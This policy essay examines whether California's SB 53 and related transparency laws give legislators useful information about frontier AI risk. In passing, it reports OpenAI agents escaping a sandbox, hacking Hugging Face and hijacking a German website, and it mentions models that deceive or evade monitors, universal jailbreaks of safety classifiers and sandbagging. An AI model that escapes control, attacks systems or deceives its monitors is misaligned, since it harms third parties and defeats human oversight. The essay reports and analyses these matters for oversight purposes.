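*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. On 65 weighted criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

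The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and a nuclear plant is a demanding standard for a software company. The vague wording they found is harder to excuse. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and none scored as much as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Unless a company explains what counts as "severe", its promise to act when a risk becomes severe is compatible with almost any decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's internal work on risk than for outsiders who want to hold it to account.

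Those frameworks came before SB 53's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the law's first months. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute found that these five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the laws may have led them to write more. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It remained unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to the decision to release a model.

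The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, and its grades combine different kinds of criteria. For example, its information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The specific gaps it identifies are more useful to legislators than the letter grades.

Some of the vagueness comes from the statute itself. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's text against ten principles for governing AI, marking three "partial", five "vague" and two "absent". Much of its criticism is that SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, require audits or create a regulator, which a disclosure law does not set out to do. The analysis also objects that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a fair description of the frameworks but not of the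 transparency reports, in which large developers must summarize the results of their risk assessments.

### When a company changes its promises

A statement of intentions can still be informative if readers notice when the company changes it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for any material change to its framework. To test how much such explanations reveal, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies. For each material change to a commitment, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

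xAI published no account of its four revisions. The accounts of the other eight covered 392 material changes. They left out 118 of these (30 percent) altogether. For another 134 (34 percent) they gave only a partial indication, such as naming a group of commitments without explaining how it had changed.

| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Changes not clearly identified |
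|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% |

Excluding newly added commitments, three-quarters of the changes across all 12 revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to properly identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

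One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds, for example, used to cover a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company later replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", and in its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". A legislator who had hoped to call a hearing when a model reached the 2x mark would have lost that trigger without being told.

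Companies did not clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign that it helped. Zhu's explanation is that a company can write a justification for changing its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each change and its direction. A marked-up copy would show every edit automatically. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

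Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, whose clause on revisions closely follows SB 53's wording. Its changelog describes four versions, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models disagreed mostly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 30 percent figure for changes that companies never mentioned is more reliable than the combined 64 percent.

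### One model, five questions

Suppose a congressional aide has a few days in February 2026 to prepare a hearing on AI and hacking. OpenAI has just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The aide has the model's system card and OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

**What can the model do?** The aide gets a clear answer, which gives grounds for holding the hearing. OpenAI placed the model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no earlier model had reached that level. The company was in effect classifying the model as capable enough to facilitate significant cyber harm (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A company has some reason to exaggerate here, since a dangerous coding model is also an impressive one, but OpenAI also had a reason not to give the rating lightly,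 because it triggers duties under the framework.

**How did the company test it, and who did the testing?** The answer is weaker on the point that mattered most, whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework provides for these safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The company decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It used substitute tests, and its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The aide can see that the two sides disagree but has no way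 to find out who is right.

Developers must describe and justify their redactions, so the aide can at least ask about what was removed. Omissions are harder to notice, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments and nothing in a summary shows that the company left out an awkward test.

**How does the company use the model internally?** OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as typical of what companies volunteer. The disclosure is useful because it shows that OpenAI's models help build their successors. But it leaves out how long the models work without a person steering them and how much of their work anyone reviews.

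A congressional aide would not see SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also fails to specify what information about internal use those summaries should contain. They suggest details that an official could compare between companies:

- whether models typically run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
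- how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models;
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are;
- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors.

Some of this would help competitors or attackers, so they would publish only outlines and give regulators the rest. They also describe how David Rein, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Even with complete candour, Anthropic could not have disclosed these flaws, because it did not know about them.

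The aide could not tell from the framework what would stop a release. OpenAI described the wording on the extra safeguards as "ambiguous". It explained in the system card that it read the safeguards as necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the card came out with the model, so readers had to guess beforehand what OpenAI would do. OpenAI's leaders could also override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute urged the company to end, so an objection from that group might not prevent a release.

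The aide has learned that OpenAI considers its model dangerous, that the case for omitting some safeguards depends on the company's judgement, and that a central rule in its framework is unclear. This is enough to write several good hearing questions, and it could persuade a legislator to require clearer thresholds or outside testing. The documents are more than symbolic under the strict definition, but they don't contain enough information to judge whether the release was safe.

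### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be particularly embarrassing because SB 53 requires a company only to choose its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

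The allegation counts partly in the law's favour. Within days of a release, an outside group compared two public documents and could point to a legal duty that the company might have breached. In 2024 the same discrepancy would have been only a broken promise. But the dispute also shows how unclear wording benefits a company. If a framework can be read two ways, the company can choose the convenient reading after it has built the model, and a prosecutor then has to prove that the other was correct. Stelling and colleagues had noted before the law took effect that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

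California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the hacking of Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes on unfair competition and nuisance rather than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. SB 53 forbids similar conduct, but the older statutes are not confined to catastrophic risk.

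According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure did not come from a system card. His office was already investigating and had issued subpoenas, which he alleges the company answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may dispute this account, but if the figure is right, the public had not known about dozens of events directly relevant to catastrophic risks, despite the law written to reveal those risks.

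The attack on Hugging Face also became public independently of SB 53. Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the intrusion, and OpenAI connected it to its own testing days later, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. KQED also reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover later cases involving Anthropic and Meta, or a case from May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that the law "was designed to be updated".

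The charge of symbolism is therefore much stronger against SB 53's incident reports than against its system cards. The law gives the impression that companies must tell the state when they lose control of a model, but in 2026 companies lost control of models and were not required to report it. A legislator who was reassured by an empty incident summary would be worse informed than one who had never received it.

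### Why disclosure laws disappoint

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure rarely helps the people it is for. They looked at documents such as loan papers, privacy notices and medical consent forms. For disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and readers must notice it, understand it and use it well, and at least one of these steps usually fails.

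Critics of disclosure focus mainly on its readers. A single disclosure can be too long or technical to absorb. Even a short one competes with all the others a person meets in a week, so it is sensible to ignore most of them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the critics' argument that most people find the flood of information neither comprehensible nor useful.

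Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explained why lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws. Disclosure costs the government little, offends few people and looks like a response to whatever scandal prompted it. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers can require a longer one. This is the general argument that disclosure laws are symbolic, and because it concerns why legislators pass them, it applies even to legislators with good staff.

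Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of 18 transparency policies, though they too found many that were ineffective or even counterproductive. They argued that the successful policies gave people information when and where they made a decision, in a form that fit how they already decided, and that people's choices then affected companies enough to change their conduct. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, post hygiene grades at the door, where diners see them as they choose where to eat. A restaurant with a C loses customers until it cleans its kitchen. For a policy to last, somebody must also keep improving it as companies find loopholes.

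Shen and colleagues apply this kind of criticism to laws about AI training data rather than to SB 53. They describe three gaps, which they call fallacies.

The specification gap arises when the information a law requires falls short of the law's purpose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data includes personal information. A woman who wants to know whether a company used her medical records can't tell from a yes. She would need a way to search the data. The enforcement gap arises when a company must disclose more than anyone can check. Outsiders can't confirm a description of training data by prompting the model, because a model can memorize a text without reproducing it. The impact gap arises when a company discloses everything accurately but neither its conduct nor the public's understanding changes.

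SB 53 has the first two gaps. To decide whether to set a security standard for model weights, legislators need to know how well current protections work, but the law requires companies only to describe their approach. California also has no routine inspections to check whether these descriptions are true.

### Readers who have staff

Legislators are better placed to use disclosures than the borrowers and patients Ben-Shahar and Schneider had in mind. A borrower usually faces the paperwork alone, with a few minutes to sign it. A legislator can give a system card to an aide, ask committee staff for an analysis or call a professor, and one competent reader's analysis can serve the whole legislature. Legislators can also use work that outsiders have published. The Midas Project read OpenAI's documents and published a complaint, and Zhu's comparison involved tracing 710 commitments, which few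 legislators would do themselves. Length should therefore be less of a problem here than it is in consumer disclosure.

The expert groups that read AI disclosures most closely tend to favour stricter rules, and the companies employ people to give legislators a more favourable account of the same documents. When one side tells an aide that a company has violated the rules and the other says it has fully complied, the aide has to read the original or decide whom to trust.

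AI disclosures are also harder to compare than restaurant hygiene grades, which mean the same thing across a city. Each AI company sets its own danger thresholds, so a legislator can't assume that "high" in OpenAI's framework matches any level in Anthropic's. A rough ranking may be enough for a consumer choosing between two products, but someone writing a rule for the whole industry needs to know what the companies' categories have in common.

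Some disclosures reach legislators at more useful times than others. Companies publish system cards when they release models, which may be in the middle of a summer recess. California's yearly incident summary fits the legislative calendar better, because it is due from January and members must introduce most of their bills by a deadline in February. However, the summary contains less information than the other disclosures.

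Restaurant grades and AI disclosures differ most in how readers' reactions affect the company. A clean restaurant gains from posting its grade because diners leave the dirty one next door. Legislators usually respond to an alarming report with a rule for every large developer, including the one that reported honestly. The candid company gets bad publicity and no advantage over a rival that wrote vaguely. Companies could then learn from the legislature's reaction to reveal less next time, the reverse of Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle. Standard questions and outside checks would weaken that incentive by leaving companies less freedom to choose how frank to be.

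Legislative staff can't recover a test result that a company left out of its report, but they can draft a question for a committee chair to ask the company's chief executive at a hearing. If the answer is evasive, the legislature can issue a subpoena. A vague system card is therefore more useful to legislators than to consumers, who lack these powers, provided that somebody notices what is missing. However, the Attorney General's complaint shows that even a subpoena may produce redacted pages.

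## What disclosure costs the firms

Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold documents. Disclosure takes staff time and can reveal methods that competitors would copy or safeguards that attackers would study. Some companies also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to publish anything. Careful drafting removes only some of these costs.

### Staff time and money

Under President Biden, the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a comparable reporting rule. It would have required developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two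 months of one person's time.

The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the bureau that the figure was far too low. Their members would have had to do the paperwork, so they had an interest in a high estimate. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart, writing for AEI, asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. The method is weak, and Rinehart calls the results a "gut check".

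The table below prices the hours at $100.61 each, the hourly wage for lawyers in an official California study of privacy rules. It compares the resulting costs with the revenue of a company that just qualifies as large under SB 53.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau's 333 hours | $34,000 | 0.007% |
| The highest chatbot estimate, 1,140 hours | $115,000 | 0.02% |
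| All 5,000 hours falling on one company | $503,000 | 0.1% |
| Wan's upper figure | $815,500 | 0.16% |

SB 53 probably costs more than the federal rule would have. It requires public documents, which a company's lawyers will check closely because a false statement can bring a penalty. Outside lawyers charge much more than $100 an hour. But even ten times Wan's upper figure would be only 1.6 percent of revenue at the threshold. Developers below the threshold have much less to publish, and they also have large budgets. Training a model large enough to fall under SB 53 costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

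Rinehart's article also contains cost estimates in the billions, but those are for California privacy rules that could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. They are a poor guide to the cost of a law that covers a handful of AI developers.

Testing a model can cost a company more than writing the disclosure. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests in which a model works through long programming or research tasks need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They still propose that companies report such scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They doubt this would be too burdensome, since companies already publish similar scores when they release a model.

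The large developers were also already doing much of what SB 53 requires before it passed. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. For these companies, the main new burdens are legal review and losing the freedom to stop publishing. Anthropic presented that loss of freedom as an advantage, arguing that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

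CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were more worried about penalties. In a joint letter, they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts within the 15 days it has to report an incident. The law partly meets these complaints, since $1 million is the maximum and a developer can amend its report later. A legislature could also add a grace period for late or incomplete forms, but not for lies about risk. The groups also complained that the bill was too lenient on smaller developers of powerful models.

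Complying with any disclosure law takes some staff time, but at these amounts the cost is a serious objection only if the law's thresholds are low enough to cover startups or university laboratories.

### Trade secrets

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013, California's law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Under the law, developers must publish a summary covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and whether the developer bought or licensed them. A competitor could use a detailed list of sources to decide which suppliers to approach.

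Because a trade secret can count as property, xAI also argues that California is taking its property without compensation. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that this claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. That helps xAI, because the law covers models released since January 2022, well before the Legislature passed it. But OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing, and OpenAI's was particularly general. If the Attorney General accepts summaries like these, which may not tell readers much, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable.

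Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction rule a "safety valve" that makes a property claim less likely to succeed. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wanted the law to exempt confidential information altogether, so that companies would not have to justify redactions. Under their version, a reader could not tell whether a short document was complete.

Information about internal use is harder to protect because it can reveal a company's plans. Charnock and colleagues point out that rivals could learn of a new training run long before release from figures on how a company divides its computing power. Rivals might then speed up their own work, which would harm the public as well as the company. Their remedies include publishing some information after a short delay and showing the details to outside evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

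Those measures would not prevent embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator may be alarmed to learn how little human oversight a model has, however discreetly the company reports it. The company may suffer as a result, but legislators shouldn't count that harm against the law, because they passed the law to find such things out.

The trade-secret objection is therefore strong against a law that demands detailed publication and allows no redactions. If the law allows redactions and provides a confidential channel, the remaining problem is mostly for readers, who have to trust the company's reasons for redacting something.

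### Details that help attackers

Some information is dangerous to publish, whoever owns it. If a developer published the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, others could copy them. A detailed account of the developer's monitoring would help a hacker, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use it to evade the monitoring.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet raised this objection even to SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the Office of Emergency Services and that, without "ironclad safeguards", the law could make people less safe. The concern is reasonable, because an office that collects such documents from every large developer is an attractive target and the law's confidentiality rules do not prevent theft.

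The groups also wrote that the governor's working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted is milder. In it, the working group advised that companies can publish general details about risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them. A short confidential summary is compatible with that advice.

Controlled disclosure can also improve security. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their defences. The danger therefore comes from publishing exact methods or sending them to an office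 that can't protect them, and a legislature can avoid requiring either.

### Looking less hard

A company that must publish its safety test results may choose not to run the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $1 million. It has a 70 percent chance of a reassuring result, which would bring in $3 million of extra sales, and a 30 percent chance of an alarming one, which would cost the company $10 million if customers heard about it. If the company can stay silent about bad news, the test has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 1, or $1.1 million, so the company runs it. If the company must publish the result either way, the expected value falls by 0.3 × 10, to a loss of $1.9 million, so the company skips the test.

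In a model by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2012), a disclosure duty gives consumers more of what companies already know, but companies learn more when they can keep quiet about bad results. The difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure disappears if companies have to pay for all the harm their products cause, because they then bear the cost of a danger whether or not they disclose it.

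Evidence from the chemical industry fits part of this account. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that planned to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency and submit any safety data it held, but it generally did not have to generate any. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. The figure shows that a duty to share data does not by itself produce much data. It is not evidence that the duty discouraged testing, because testing is expensive and many companies might have skipped it anyway.

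Heart surgery provides more direct evidence that people change their conduct to improve a published score. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of bypass patients in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals then selected healthier patients, and that outcomes worsened for sicker patients. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that it expects its model to pass.

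SB 53 gives developers some room to do this, because they write the frameworks that say which assessments they must run. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that monitors its models less closely will have less to report. Companies can also write less down, as legal advice quoted by Casper and colleagues recommends, or water down what they publish. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Eric Goldman expected compliance teams to do so under a social media law that he opposed.

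Developers still have reasons to test their models when they must disclose the results. They need to know what their models can do in order to sell them, and a high score on a hacking or biology test can serve as advertising. The temptation to skip testing should be greater for tests that can bring only bad news, such as tests of whether a model deceives its monitors. Charnock and colleagues also cite research finding that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect an audit.

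Better wording alone won't solve this problem. Legislators could require particular tests or let outsiders run them, but either measure goes beyond disclosure. Anyone who wants to start with a pure disclosure law therefore has to accept that companies will control how much there is to disclose.

### Different rules in different states

Companies that operate nationally complain about having to follow different laws in different states. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, wrote that the federal government would ideally handle frontier AI safety, though it did not want to wait for federal action. A single federal standard could save companies money, but they could also gain if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, so their preference for one isn't evidence that complying with differing state laws is expensive.

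The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the main differences between California's law and New York's RAISE Act:

- California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours and applies a "reasonable belief" standard.
- New York requires developers to register and provide corporate information, while California protects whistleblowers.
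- New York's regulators can make detailed rules, while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature.
- New York can fine repeat offenders $3 million, three times California's maximum.

A developer could handle many of these differences by meeting the stricter requirement everywhere, for example by preparing every incident report within 72 hours and sending California a copy. Its lawyers would still have to determine whether each event qualified in each state and watch for new rules from New York. This is a minor burden for a company with a legal department, but it grows with every state that passes its own version.

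The two laws are also more similar than they might have been. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. California barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier developers separately.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker against disclosure laws than against rules of conduct. A company can publish one long document that satisfies several states, but it can't easily build a different model for each state. Rules of conduct may also diverge more, and companies have more reason to fight them. In 2026, xAI and the US Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). States could reduce the cost of disclosure by agreeing on common definitions and a shared form for reporting incidents.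 The complaint is not an argument against a federal disclosure law, which would end the patchwork if it replaced the state laws.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it also protects companies. When a state orders a developer to publish a document, a court may ask whether the state has a good enough reason. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might apply.

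| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | To commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | To factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

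The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but it left out that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could make him add that fact. Judges have since applied the test to cigarette warnings and to labels showing where meat comes from. But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centers because abortion was a controversial subject, and companies have since disputed what counts as "uncontroversial."

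#### X Corp. v. Bonta

California lost an important case when X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued over AB 587. The 2022 law required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and to count the posts they flagged and removed in each category.

The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that platforms only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that reports on these categories were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail that test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged the court to rule against the law.

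California settled in February 2025, Tech Policy Press reported. The final judgment permanently bars the state from enforcing the reporting duties on those categories, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. X had not appealed over the duty to post its terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit left that duty in place. The main problem was that the state chose politically charged categories and required companies to report on them.

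#### xAI v. Bonta

AB 2013 requires developers to publish factual summaries of their training data. xAI, which had tied for the lowest score on the 2025 transparency index, argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say by exposing biases in that data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found, in an order quoted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and that nothing in the law's text showed a plan to control what models say.

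The victory was tentative. Bernal applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than it needs to.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Columbia University's Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supported the state and asked for a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products, as it explains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28, 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and AB 2013 remained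 in force.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. ARI, which joined a brief on California's side, thought such a ruling was unlikely but would be very damaging. Even unsuccessful suits can disrupt enforcement if courts suspend laws while they decide. A narrow ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other transparency laws much less.

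#### How SB 53 might fare

SB 53 raises a harder constitutional question than AB 2013 because a risk assessment involves judgement. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required businesses to "opine" on those risks. The court has also rejected cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic risk from AI.

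SB 53 doesn't make any company declare its models dangerous, which counts in its favour. It lets companies write vague frameworks, and that freedom may also make the law easier to defend in court. But a legislature doesn't have to accept vagueness for its law to survive a challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgements, and many of the most useful questions are factual, such as how long a model runs without a person steering it.

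The advice to connect disclosures to a product is harder to follow when the aim is to inform legislators. California defends AB 2013 as helping customers, but nobody can buy a model that a company uses only internally. A confidential filing may be easier to defend than a public one, though AB 587's reports also went to the Attorney General, and that did not protect them in court. A legislature that wants facts about unreleased models would therefore be wise to state a public safety purpose and explain why it needs each fact.

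## Whether new information changes what legislators do

To test whether officials respond to information, political scientists have given facts to a randomly chosen group of them and compared what they did afterward with what other officials did. Because the selection is random, a difference between the groups is probably due to the information. The best-known of these experiments concern veterans' benefits, public spending and local taxes rather than AI.

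### Briefings in a state legislature

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran such an experiment while working as an intern in an unnamed Southern state legislature. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs. For each of 76 members of the lower house, he picked four of 16 veterans' bills at random and explained them in person, using a short report on each bill's purpose and cost. The other 12 bills served as the comparison for that member. One of the 16 bills would have helped student officers keep a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

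Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Cosponsoring a bill requires little of a legislator, but it is a public act rather than an answer to a survey. The effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which members would have heard of anyway. This suggests that the briefings did more than remind members that the bills existed.

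Information could also reduce support. One bill contained a drafting error, which the briefing criticized. Ninety-three percent of the members who were not briefed on the bill voted for it, and support among briefed members was 17 points lower. The sponsor fixed the error after the briefings, so some members may have voted against a flaw that no longer existed. Zelizer warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single bill, but legislators working on AI face a similar risk, because a company can replace a model within months of describing it.

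The briefings mainly affected members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of past support, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. It made little difference to members who rarely backed the sponsor. This pattern is less certain than the main result because Zelizer could not assign members' sympathies at random. If the pattern holds for AI, an alarming report would mostly turn sympathetic legislators into active supporters and have little effect on sceptics.

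Briefing one legislator can also influence others. Most legislators in this state shared office suites, and using data from a second experiment, Zelizer estimated that briefing a member's officemate was nearly 80 percent as effective as briefing the member. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes a related finding that when legislators join a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A few members who understand AI disclosures could therefore influence many who haven't read them.

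Who delivers the information also matters. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) returned to the same legislature and assigned 24 members to hear from a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' bills and 29 to hear the same information from the caucus staffer, in both cases face to face. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points after adjustment for differences between the bills, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect.

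In three experiments in a Northern state, each with about 200 legislators, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators fact sheets and asked them to tweet support for education funding. These experiments also found no effect, and in the last one nobody in either group tweeted. Such emails are easy to ignore, so the face-to-face comparison is more informative, though it involved few members and only one staffer. The result is discouraging for AI watchdogs and companies, since legislators have reason to treat both as advocates.

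### Voters' opinions and mayors' letters

Legislators also respond to information about their voters' opinions. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They sent district-level results to a random half of the state's legislators, and these legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A later reanalysis suggested that the information had also spread between legislators and that the total effect was nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a coding error, but the correction did not concern the original result.

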